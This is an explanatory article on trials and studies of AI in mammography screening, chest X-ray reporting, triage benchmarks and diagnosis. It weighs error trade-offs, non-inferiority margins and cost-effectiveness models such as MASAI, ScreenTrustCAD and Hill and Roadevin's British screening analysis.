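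Most European programmes use *double reading*, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. If they disagree, or if both suspect cancer, radiologists usually discuss the scan before deciding whether to recall the woman. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is one extra cancer for about 2,300 extra readings, and many countries are short of radiologists to do them. The second reading is an obvious place to try AI because it takes a lot of work per cancer found and a human reader remains if the software is wrong.

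Researchers can count false alarms soon after screening, when further tests clear the woman, but missed cancers take years to appear. They measure misses by counting *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a screen that found nothing. This is an imperfect count of mistakes because some of these tumours were invisible at the time of the screen. Lång and colleagues report that in past studies only about 20 to 30 percent of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram.

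### The MASAI trial

The largest completed trial is Sweden's MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how radiologists read scans in the AI group. A program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and on scans scoring 8 or more they could also switch on marks around suspicious spots after first looking without them. For the riskiest 1 percent of scans, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Only 7.2 percent of scans scored 10, so most women in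 the AI group had one human reader instead of two, and all had at least one.

In January 2026, after two years of follow-up, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table combines these results with the earlier counts from Hernström and colleagues and raw numbers from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

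| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with seven more false alarms. The number of false alarms was low largely because the radiologists recalled only 38.9 percent of the women in the software's highest-risk group.

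The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening than the control group, but only 11 fewer interval cancers. After two years the totals were 420 and 355, although random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group. Chance may explain part of that gap. The rest are presumably cancers that women in the control group also had but that nobody had found yet, or cancers that would never have caused symptoms. Finding the second kind is *overdiagnosis*, and it leads to unnecessary treatment.

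The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring about overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues report that 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, and that the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade tumours confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless. But missing a cancer that the next screen would have caught anyway is less harmful than missing one that is later found as a lump, so assigning the same cost to every miss would overstate the value of most of the 76 detections. If AI mainly brought detection forward, the next screening round should find fewer cancers in the AI group.

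### How much worse the AI group was allowed to do

MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, which aims to show that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a set amount, the *non-inferiority margin*. Researchers use this design because no trial can prove that two rates are exactly equal. They have to choose the margin before they see the results so that they can't pick one the results happen to meet.

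MASAI's margin allowed for up to 20 percent more interval cancers in the AI group than in the control group. The AI group had 12 percent fewer, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial succeeded because the upper end of that interval, the worst result still reasonably compatible with the data, was just below the permitted ratio of 1.20. A smaller trial with the same 12 percent reduction would have had a wider interval and could have failed.

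The result does not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's report presents the 12 percent difference as a reduction achieved by AI. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that the fall was not statistically significant. The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031), though it depends partly on those 65 additional cancers.

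A non-inferiority margin sets how much extra harm is acceptable in return for less reading work. Lång and colleagues say they set theirs by considering reading work and interval cancers together. A 20 percent increase over the control group's rate would be 0.35 more interval cancers per 1,000 women. At the invented screening programme's $100,000 per miss, that would be $35 of extra harm for each woman screened, which is acceptable only if the saved reading is worth at least as much. A hospital that values misses differently should compare the confidence interval with its own margin, and need not accept the trial's conclusion of non-inferiority.

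### Scans that no radiologist reads

A bolder scheme leaves low-risk scans without any human reader. Elías-Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast cancer screening*, tested this on 31,301 women in Spain between March 2022 and January 2024. Their trial was *paired*: every woman's scan went through both methods. In the standard method, two radiologists read each scan independently. In the other, software cleared the low-risk scans and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

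With AI, the radiologists' workload fell by 63.6 percent, and detection rose by 15.2 percent, from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 14.8 percent, and the recall rate failed its non-inferiority test. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, gives the recall rate as 4.8 percent without AI and 5.5 percent with it.

Per 1,000 women, the AI method recalled seven more, of whom about one had cancer and six did not. Counting errors alone, this is a good trade if a miss costs more than six times as much as a false alarm. At the invented prices of $500 for a false alarm and $100,000 for a miss, the decision is easy, and it would still be easy if early detection were worth only a tenth of the price of a miss. The programme was already recalling between six and seven healthy women for each cancer it found, so the extra cancers came at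 about the usual rate, though most of the women who have the extra tests still do not benefit from them.

The higher recall rate must have come from the scans that radiologists read with AI support, because a scan that the software clears never leads to a recall. Leaving scans unread can only reduce recalls and detections, while AI support for the remaining scans increased both. With ordinary mammograms, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recalls by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast, both stayed about the same and the workload still fell by 65.5 percent.

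MASAI used the same software version, Transpara 1.7, with hardly any extra false alarms. One likely reason is that radiologists in Malmö could refer a doubtful scan to a meeting of two colleagues. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, an earlier study of the screening programme in Córdoba where the Spanish trial took place, reports that the programme recalls a woman whenever either reader asks for it, without discussion. If this explains the difference, a buyer could get quite different errors from the same product by changing how readers decide on recalls.

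*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* uses Norwegian records to estimate how many cancers such a scheme would leave among the unread scans. If software had cleared the 70 percent of scans with the lowest scores, it would have missed 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists found, or about one for every 9,500 screens in the dataset. If it had cleared 90 percent, it would have missed 423. The lowest 70 percent also included 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers, but radiologists had missed these at double reading too, so leaving those scans unread would not have lost any further detections.

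### AI as the only first reader

The best-known figures for reading by AI alone come from ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier trial at a Stockholm hospital. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) report the trial in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. Two radiologists and an AI system independently read the scans of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out what would have happened with any combination of first readers.

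| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at first reading | 4,104 | 4,972 | 3,162 |
| Recalled after discussion | 1,629 | 1,556 | 861 |
| Recalled without cancer | 1,379 | 1,295 | 615 |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 |

AI alone found 4.43 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 4.50 for two radiologists, and led to the recall of 1.55 percent of women instead of 2.93 percent. It missed a net four more cancers and avoided 764 false alarms. At the invented prices, the four misses cost $400,000 and the avoided false alarms save $382,000, so the errors nearly cancel out, not counting the reduction in readings. The estimate of four is uncertain, because the confidence interval runs from 7 percent fewer cancers found to 4 percent more, or from about 17 fewer to 10 more.

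That interval was well within the trial's margin, which allowed for detecting up to 15 percent fewer cancers. Dembrower and colleagues took the 15 percent from an earlier study, in which the least sensitive quarter of radiologists had 15 percent lower sensitivity than the most sensitive quarter. A margin set this way would let a whole programme fall from the standard of its best readers to that of its worst and still pass, although it makes some sense because women can't choose who reads their scans. AI alone would have failed with a margin of 5 percent.

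The net figure of four is the difference between the 23 cancers that the AI system missed but at least one radiologist flagged and the 19 that it flagged but both radiologists missed. Someone who gives extra weight to misses that a human would have avoided would apply that weight to all 23.

"AI alone" also overstates the software's role, because radiologists still discussed every scan it flagged and dismissed almost three-quarters of them. Without that discussion, the recall rate would have been 5.7 percent, about twice the rate for two radiologists. They also knew when two colleagues had already read a scan and found nothing. Dembrower and colleagues think this made the radiologists too ready to dismiss the software's findings, so the trial underestimates how many cancers AI can detect. Knowing the earlier readings probably also reduced false alarms, and radiologists would not have that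 information in a service where AI was the only first reader.

Another drawback of the paired design is that the trial can't compare interval cancers between the methods, as MASAI could. Every woman had all three readings, so none had a cancer missed through being screened by the AI system alone. The hospital chose the more cautious option. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that a radiologist supported by AI has read its screening mammograms since June 2023.

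### Other programmes and newer software

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with about a million screens. Overall, detection was 1 percent higher with AI and recalls were unchanged, a much smaller benefit than in MASAI, where AI increased the number of cancers found at screening by 29 percent. But only two of the 13 studies tested AI in a working service, as ScreenTrustCAD and MASAI did, and most of the other 11 simulated its use on old scans. A simulation can show which scans the software would flag but not how seeing the score would change a radiologist's reading, and that change may account for much of MASAI's gain.

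Results from live programmes vary too. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* cites a Danish programme in which detection rose by 1 per 1,000 and recalls fell by 20.5 percent, whereas recalls rose in Spain. The Danish comparison was not randomised, so other changes in the programme may have contributed.

A threshold that works on old scans can fail on new ones, as happened with Google's system. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that, on 115,973 past British mammograms, the system had higher sensitivity than the first human reader (54.1 against 43.7 percent) and slightly lower specificity (94.3 against 95.2 percent). This means about five more false alarms for each extra cancer detected, before any second reader or discussion. When the researchers ran the system at 12 sites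 without letting it affect care, they had to reset the threshold because the new scans differed too much from the old ones. Dembrower and colleagues had a milder version of the same problem, as their threshold raised detection by more than the planned 2 percent.

Trials also take longer than software development. MASAI enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and reported interval cancers almost five years later. By then Transpara had reached version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 1.7, which MASAI used, on Norwegian scans. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1 percent. The share of interval cancers given the top score barely changed, from 45.0 to 44.5 percent. Under MASAI's rules, the new version would send more of the cancers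 that radiologists already catch to a second reader, but no more of those they miss. The upgrade is probably safe, but MASAI did not test it.

More randomised evidence is coming. Syfrah, which reproduces trial registrations, lists a Norwegian trial with a target of 150,000 women. A British trial that replaces the second reader with AI will enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026). These trials matter because only one randomised trial has shown increased detection, in one country and with one AI system, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The review finds good support for AI as a second reader but not as a replacement for radiologists. Gommers likewise told ecancer that MASAI does not support replacing radiologists, since at least one radiologist still read every scan.

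### Faults that a trial is too small to show

These trials compare averages, which can improve even when one group of patients does worse. In MASAI, screening detected more cancers of most types in the AI group than in the control group, but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance, but a real weakness in detecting these cancers would produce much the same result at first. Hernström and colleagues note that an earlier Spanish study found a similar pattern, though another study found no sign that the software gives these cancers low scores.

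Rare failures are harder still to rule out. Even if a failure affected each woman independently, its absence from MASAI's 53,043 AI-supported screens would only show, with 95% confidence by the rule of three, that it happens less than once in about 17,700 screens. A fault in the shared software would not be independent across women, and MASAI is close to a single observation of such faults because it tested one software version with one make of X-ray machine and one group of radiologists, most of them experienced. The software failed to process 342 scans in the AI group, but the failures were obvious to everyone, and those women received the usual care.

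An unnoticed fault would do more harm, and how much depends on the reading scheme. Suppose a change to the X-ray machines makes the software score every scan too low for a month, during which a programme screens 10,000 women. With MASAI's rules, one radiologist would still read each scan. The programme might miss the four or five cancers that a second reading usually adds, or more if the low scores made the radiologist less alert. With the Spanish rules, nobody would read the scans, and the 60 or 70 cancers the programme would normally find would go undetected until the next round or until the women had symptoms. A daily check on the share of low-risk scans would catch this fault, but probably not one that hides a single type of tumour.

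## Tests in which AI and clinicians judge the same cases

A screening trial needs tens of thousands of people and takes years. Researchers can get results faster by giving an AI system and clinicians the same stored cases and comparing their mistakes. The correct answer for each case is already known, usually from a panel of experts or a later diagnosis.

Testing an AI system and clinicians on the same cases shows which cases each gets wrong, as well as how many. Suppose a radiologist and an AI system each miss 100 of 1,000 tumours, a sensitivity of 90 percent. If they miss the same 100, replacing the radiologist with the AI system would not change which tumours are found, and neither would using both. If they miss entirely different tumours, replacing the radiologist would change which 100 tumours are missed. Using both would find all 1,000, but would also produce the false alarms of both.

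### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Chest X-rays make up around 40 percent of diagnostic imaging, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays in Britain have waited more than 30 days for a report, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). One proposal is to let software report the normal ones, so that radiologists read only the rest.

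*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* pools 11 studies of such schemes. Sensitivity was 97.8 percent and specificity 94.8 percent, but the confidence interval for specificity runs from 53.0 to 99.7 percent, so the software could falsely flag anywhere from 0.3 to 47 percent of normal X-rays. On average, the software cleared 42.3 percent of the X-rays. The review calls this a weighted average, but it counts small and large datasets equally. Weighting by the number of X-rays would give about 77 percent, largely because of two very large datasets. In one, the software cleared 99.8 percent of a million X-rays but missed a third of the abnormal ones.

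The review compares its 97.8 percent with a range of 53.6 to 95.5 percent for radiologists. That range comes from two papers on lung cancer, so those radiologists were reading different images and looking for only one disease. Only three of the 11 studies compared AI and radiologists on the same X-rays. In one of them, the AI system caught 99.1 percent of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 72.3 percent for the radiologists' reports, but it cleared only 28 percent of the normal ones. The review rates the certainty of its evidence as low, yet concludes that these systems are ready for clinical use.

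*Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations* (Vasilev, Sychev and colleagues, 2025) ran three AI products on 575,549 routine chest examinations in Moscow. It is the largest study of its kind under working conditions. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) was a year-long *silent trial* in Britain, in which the software read the X-rays but its answers didn't affect anybody's care.

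| | Moscow | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 575,549 | 63,083 |
| Cleared by the software | 315,491 | 12,422 |
| Clinically significant misses | 290 | 31 |
| Misses as a share of all X-rays | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Misses as a share of cleared X-rays | 0.09% | 0.25% |

Both studies report a miss rate of 0.05 percent, but they divide the misses by all X-rays, including those a radiologist would still read. The last row shows the risk of a miss for a patient whose X-ray the software clears, which is about one in 1,100 in Moscow and one in 400 in Britain. The British hospitals probably had sicker patients, since the Moscow examinations were routine check-ups.

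The review lists no false alarms for the Moscow study, which is hard to believe. It would mean that 45 percent of people at routine check-ups had an abnormal chest X-ray, while the review gives the usual share as 1 to 20 percent. The study counted age-related changes and signs of past surgery as abnormal, so almost anything the software flagged may have been counted as correct.

The break-even rule depends on the difference between the AI system's misses and the radiologists'. Neither study can provide it, because both took the radiologist's report as correct unless the software disagreed with it. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* looked for radiologists' misses. Software compared 25,104 X-rays with the radiologists' reports and flagged 5,289 disagreements. An outside radiologist reviewed these and found 47 clinically relevant findings that the reports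 had left out, or 0.19 percent of all the X-rays. This shows that radiologists miss some findings, but it doesn't prove that they miss more than AI does, because the hospitals and the software were different. More than 99 percent of the flags were useless, but the radiologist could dismiss most at a glance and finished in under five hours, or less than seven minutes for each miss found.

### How serious the misses are

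The break-even rule assigns the same cost to every miss, which is safe only if the AI system and the practitioner miss the same kinds of thing. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, using X-rays of 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists judged 1,231 of them abnormal. The original reports had identified 87.2 percent of these as abnormal, so the researchers set the AI system's threshold to match that sensitivity. Another chest radiologist then graded every miss without knowing whether it came from the AI system or the original report.

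| Misses among 1,231 abnormal X-rays | AI system | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |
| All misses | 158 | 158 |

The AI system made as many misses as the radiologists, but almost twice as many critical ones (p = 0.01). If a critical miss cost $100,000, a significant one $10,000 and an insignificant one nothing, the AI system's misses would cost $3.2 million and the radiologists' $1.8 million. In *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a press release from RSNA, which published the study, Plesner attributes the difference to radiologists considering the patient's symptoms and history when they read an X-ray, which the software does not do. Radiologists may also have seen some of their 100 insignificant misses and decided not to mention them.

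Lowering the threshold at which the AI system flags an X-ray as abnormal reduces its critical misses. Once its sensitivity reached 95.4 percent, it made no more critical misses than the radiologists did. It then missed only about 57 abnormal X-rays in all, but about one in four of those misses was critical, compared with one in eleven for the radiologists. An AI system that only matched a radiologist's sensitivity would therefore make more critical misses and lower the standard of care. At 98 percent sensitivity, the system could still clear 52.7 percent of the normal X-rays.

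These results all depend on one person's grades. A finding counted as "critical" if the grader would phone the referring doctor at once, check whether somebody had already acted on it, or explicitly recommend another scan. Both a faint rib fracture and a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining met this definition. Many doctors would put these in different categories, and the gap in critical misses is only 13 X-rays. Nobody checked what happened to the patients, and Dean and colleagues found with overnight reports that even a major error need not lead to documented harm.

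Newer studies test AI that writes a full report, and most find error rates close to radiologists'. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* cites a large study in which reviewers found that 18.5 percent of AI reports and 17.8 percent of radiologists' reports missed findings, and that 11.3 percent of AI reports and 9.7 percent of radiologists' reports included false ones. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) describes another study in which 88.4 percent of AI reports and 89.2 percent of radiologists' reports were acceptable, though fewer of the AI reports were acceptable without revision.

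There is less evidence on serious errors. In *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, nine radiologists reviewed reports on 600 X-rays without knowing who had written them. They found critical errors in 3.0 percent of the original reports and 4.6 percent of the AI reports. The paper calls these rates comparable, and the difference of about ten reports could well be due to chance. But 600 X-rays are too few to rule out that the AI system makes twice as many critical errors as radiologists do, which is roughly what Plesner and colleagues found with the older kind of software.

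Results for one product are also weak evidence of how another will perform. RSNA describes a comparison of four generative models in which 28 to 67 percent of reports were acceptable and 5 to 55 percent contained invented findings, depending on the model.

A more basic problem, according to Nash and colleagues, is that radiologists have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. A finding that is normal for an old patient with chronic lung disease may be alarming in a young one, and a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear. British rules currently require a human to sign every report. Nash and colleagues suggest that if this changed, radiologists could read a random sample of the X-rays that software had cleared. At the British miss rate, a sample of 1,000 would contain only two or three significant misses, so radiologists would need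 a large sample to notice that the software was getting worse.

### Rare conditions

A common argument for keeping radiologists is that people can learn to recognise a rare disease from a few examples, whereas software needs many. *Comparative Advantage of Humans versus AI in the Long Tail* (Agarwal, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this argument on 324 chest X-rays from Stanford's hospital. For each X-ray they read, 227 radiologists gave the probability of each of 79 conditions. A program called CheXzero did the same. It had learned from X-rays paired with ordinary written reports, so it did not need labelled examples of each disease.

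Agarwal and colleagues scored CheXzero and the radiologists by *concordance*, a version of the AUC that gives the probability that a reader ranks two X-rays in the same order as a panel of chest specialists. Guessing would score 0.5. CheXzero averaged 0.67 and the radiologists 0.58. CheXzero also scored higher on the rare conditions. An older program that needed labelled examples scored 0.72, but it could assess only 12 of the 79 conditions.

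This is evidence against the argument, but the measure probably makes the software look better than it is. A tie counts as half a point. A radiologist who sensibly gives a rare disease a probability of zero on nearly every X-ray produces mostly ties, which pull her score towards 0.5, whereas a program gives almost every X-ray a slightly different value, so it has few ties. The average condition was also present in only 2.4 percent of the X-rays, or about eight of them, and for 45 of the 79 conditions the specialists judged no X-ray more likely than not to show it. Agarwal and colleagues add that a ranking does not by itself produce a decision. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and with so few cases of a rare disease there is little to base it on.

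### Cancers that only one side finds

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study, uses past mammograms to simulate replacing the second of two human readers with Google's AI system. The human and the AI together flagged 231 cancers that two humans had missed, but missed 40 that two humans had flagged. Of those 40, 35 were high-risk cancers, the kind that most needs early treatment.

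The exchange still looks favourable, since 215 of the 231 extra cancers were also high-risk. Someone who thinks causing a miss is worse than failing to prevent one would reject the exchange only if they gave each cancer missed almost six times the weight of each extra cancer found. The 35 high-risk cancers show that the second human reader was still useful. A programme that could afford it would find the most cancers by using both readers and the AI system.

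Two things make the gain less certain. First, the count was made before arbitration, the discussion that settles disagreements between readers, and arbitrators might dismiss some of the AI system's correct flags. Arbitration readings also rose by 60 percent in the simulation, although total reading time fell by 32 percent. Second, the AI system flagged a quarter of the women who later had an interval cancer, but it marked the tumour itself in only 58 percent of those cases. A radiologist who looked at the wrong spot and saw nothing might well clear the woman.

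The AI system and the human readers also differ in their false alarms. Among women attending for the first time, the AI system would have recalled 7.1 percent and the first human reader 11.8 percent. Among women who had been screened before, the AI system recalled more than the humans did. One likely reason is that radiologists can compare a new mammogram with a woman's earlier ones, but have no earlier ones to use on a first visit. If so, a programme could avoid the most recalls by relying on AI for first visits.

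### What an under-rated emergency costs

Some decisions have more than two possible answers. In *triage*, a health worker decides how urgently a patient needs care, and the decision can be wrong by one level or two. A *cost matrix* accounts for this by assigning a penalty to each combination of what the patient needed and what the worker decided.

Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026), in *IyawoBench v2.0*, use such a matrix to test language models on fever patients in Nigerian primary care. Both work for Iyawo Health, which runs an AI triage service there. Their 200 cases are invented, but follow the statistics of 1,200 real visits to 19 health centres. Their main matrix is:

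| What the patient needed | Treated at the health centre | Referred within a day | Referred at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment at the health centre | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Referral within a day | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Referral at once | 20 | 8 | 0 |

Keeping an emergency at the health centre counts as 20 times as serious an error as sending a mild case to hospital within a day. A needless urgent referral counts as three times as serious, because it takes up space in a crowded hospital.

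The next table ranks the models by accuracy and gives their average cost per case. The costs are ranges because wrongly referring a mild case costs 1 or 3, depending on the urgency. The bottom row shows a rule that sends everyone to hospital immediately.

| | Accuracy | Emergencies referred at once | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 68% | 100% | 0.9–1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 63% | 100% | 0.7–0.9 |
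| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 46% | 23% | 3.8 |
| Refer everybody at once | 50% | 100% | 1.2 |

The most accurate model does not have the lowest cost. Claude made more errors than the larger Llama model but has a lower cost, because most of its errors sent patients to hospital too urgently. The larger Llama model kept 21 patients at the health centre who needed a referral that day, and Claude kept four. Gabriel and Olawuyi report a lower cost for the larger Llama model (1.86) than for Claude (1.91), but those figures do not follow from their matrix and counts, so the table uses costs calculated from the matrix.

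A safety score can mislead if it doesn't measure how quickly patients are referred. An earlier version of the benchmark counted an emergency as safely handled if the model recommended any referral, and all three models scored 100 percent. But the smallest model's advice allowed 77 of the 100 emergency patients to wait up to a day, a delay that Gabriel and Olawuyi say is likely to be fatal in bacterial meningitis or severe sepsis.

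If so, the matrix's penalty for a delayed emergency is far too low. It is 8, compared with 3 for a needless urgent referral, so a probable death counts for less than three wasted trips to hospital. This hardly matters in the benchmark, where half the cases are emergencies. But suppose 2 percent were emergencies, 18 percent needed a referral within a day, and 80 percent were mild. With the same error rates, the smallest model would have the lowest average penalty of the three, at 0.6 to 0.7 per case, although it would still delay 77 percent of emergencies. If the penalty for a delayed emergency were 100, that model's average would rise to about 2 and would again be the highest.

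Gabriel and Olawuyi call their penalties illustrative and also try other penalty matrices. One sets a penalty of 50 for keeping an emergency at the health centre and a small penalty for a needless referral. Under that matrix, referring everybody did better than every model. It is the right choice given those penalties, but no hospital could take all those patients.

The researchers tested no health workers on these cases, so the results cannot show whether any of the models would improve on current care. They point out that the alternative in such places is often a community health worker with little training and no decision support. The cases also included temperature, blood pressure, oxygen level and malaria test result, which somebody would have to obtain accurately from a real patient before a model could use them.

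### Choosing which tests to order

A doctor making a diagnosis has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and each test costs money. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* in which an AI system and general physicians made these choices as they worked through simulated cases. The system, MAI-DxO, runs several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors. They question the simulated patient, order tests, debate the possible diagnoses and weigh what each further test would add against its price.

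Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 hard cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as diagnostic puzzles. *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that the physicians got 22 percent right from memory and 36 percent when they could use textbooks and search the internet. On more typical cases from American emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

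*微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, notes that hospitals usually give the hard cases to specialists or to a team from several departments, and the study included neither. The 83 percent is therefore evidence of what the system could add where no specialist is available, but not of whether it could replace one. This matters less for the emergency cases, which generalists do see. IT之家 also reports that much of the improvement came from the underlying language models, so the advantage may grow as newer ones come out.

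A diagnostic score does not separate misses from false alarms or measure how harmful the wrong answers were, but it does allow a rough check. MAI-DxO was wrong on 20 percent of the emergency cases and the physicians on 53 percent, so its errors would have to be more than 2.6 times as harmful on average to do more harm in total. Plesner and colleagues' results suggest that AI errors can be worse than human ones, but at the prices used above for the X-rays, the AI system's misses cost only about 1.7 times as much as the radiologists'.

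MAI-DxO's tests also cost less, at between a third and a half of the physicians' total, according to IT之家. The clinical AI tools that TechTarget described cost more than physicians. This difference may arise because MAI-DxO is designed to take a test's price into account before ordering it. The study's hard puzzle cases may also exaggerate the saving. Each has a diagnosis to find, so they don't show how much a system would spend on patients with nothing seriously wrong, who account for a large part of a clinic's unnecessary testing.

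The study used estimated prices and simulated patients. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it did not establish any effect on patients' health. Simulated patients do not get worse while waiting for a result, refuse a biopsy or forget to mention a symptom. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients in the hospital's emergency department and wards.

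## Cost-effectiveness models of AI reading

Trials and tests on stored cases count errors, but they end long before the consequences of those errors are known. A cancer missed at age 52 may mean harsher treatment at 54 and death at 60. Health economists estimate these later effects with a model that simulates patients through screening, treatment and death. They run the model once for each way of reading the scans, then compare the total costs and quality-adjusted life years (QALYs).

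### How a model turns accuracy into money

Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, built a cost-effectiveness model for the British breast screening programme, which uses double reading. Each run follows 100,000 women from the age of 50. The model assigns each woman an age at which she would die of other causes, and about 9 percent of the women get breast cancer. Each cancer becomes visible on a mammogram some time before the woman would notice it herself. If she is screened in between, the sensitivity of the reading method sets the chance that the cancer is found. Cancers found at screening are usually at an earlier stage, so they cost less to treat and fewer women die of them. A false alarm adds the cost of further tests and a small loss of quality of life.

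The accuracy figures come from the ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm. Hill and Roadevin applied the relative differences in accuracy between the trial's reading methods to the accuracy of British readers. They *discounted* later costs and QALYs by 3.5 percent a year, so £100 spent in 20 years counts as about £50 today.

A model like this gives two numbers for each strategy, and *net monetary benefit* combines them:

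> net monetary benefit = QALYs × value of one QALY − cost.

The strategy with the highest net monetary benefit is the best value. Economists call a strategy *dominant* if it costs less than current practice and yields more QALYs, which makes it better value than current practice whatever a QALY is worth. If a strategy costs more and yields more QALYs, they divide the extra cost by the extra QALYs and compare the result with a threshold. Hill and Roadevin used £20,000 per QALY, which is below the range that NICE now uses for medicines.

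### Britain: a large saving and almost no change in health

The table shows their results per woman invited, compared with two human readers.

| | One reader and AI | Two readers and AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in cost | −£31.07 | +£72.79 | −£159.55 |
| Change in QALYs | +0.00019 | +0.00023 | +0.00009 |
| Change in net monetary benefit | +£35 | −£68 | +£161 |
| Breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women (1,545 with two readers) | 1,506 | 1,491 | 1,535 |

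AI alone ranks best, almost entirely because it is cheap. Its health gain of 0.00009 QALY is about 47 minutes of full health, worth £1.80 at £20,000 per QALY. The interval runs from −0.00077 to +0.00094, so AI alone might do some harm, but the loss at the lower end is worth about £15, a tenth of the saving. AI alone would have to reduce the average woman's health by about 0.008 QALY, or three days of full health, to cancel out the saving. At £35,000 per QALY, the top of NICE's range, a loss of a little under two days would be enough.

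Two readers plus AI prevent the most deaths but cost £317,423 per QALY, about 16 times the threshold. That figure is too favourable, because a programme that buys the software could instead use it to replace one of the readers. Compared with replacing one reader, keeping both costs £104 more per woman and gains about 0.00004 QALY, or roughly £2.6 million per QALY.

The QALY figures look low next to the deaths prevented. Two readers plus AI prevent 54 deaths per 100,000 women but gain only 23 QALYs, less than half a QALY per death. Discounting explains part of this, since most of the deaths would have come decades later. If each death prevented were worth three QALYs, two readers plus AI would cost about £45,000 per QALY compared with current practice. That is still too expensive by NICE's standard, but by a much smaller margin.

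### The price of a human reading

The British saving depends mostly on the cost of a human reading, which Hill and Roadevin put at £25.11. AI costs £5.91 per scan, including a £2.02 licence fee and £3.89 for computing, governance and staff time. Two human readings cost £50.22, so using AI alone saves about £44 a scan. The total saving of £159.55 equals the saving on 3.6 scans, which is about right for seven invitations after allowing for discounting and missed appointments. Doubling the cost of AI did not change the ranking.

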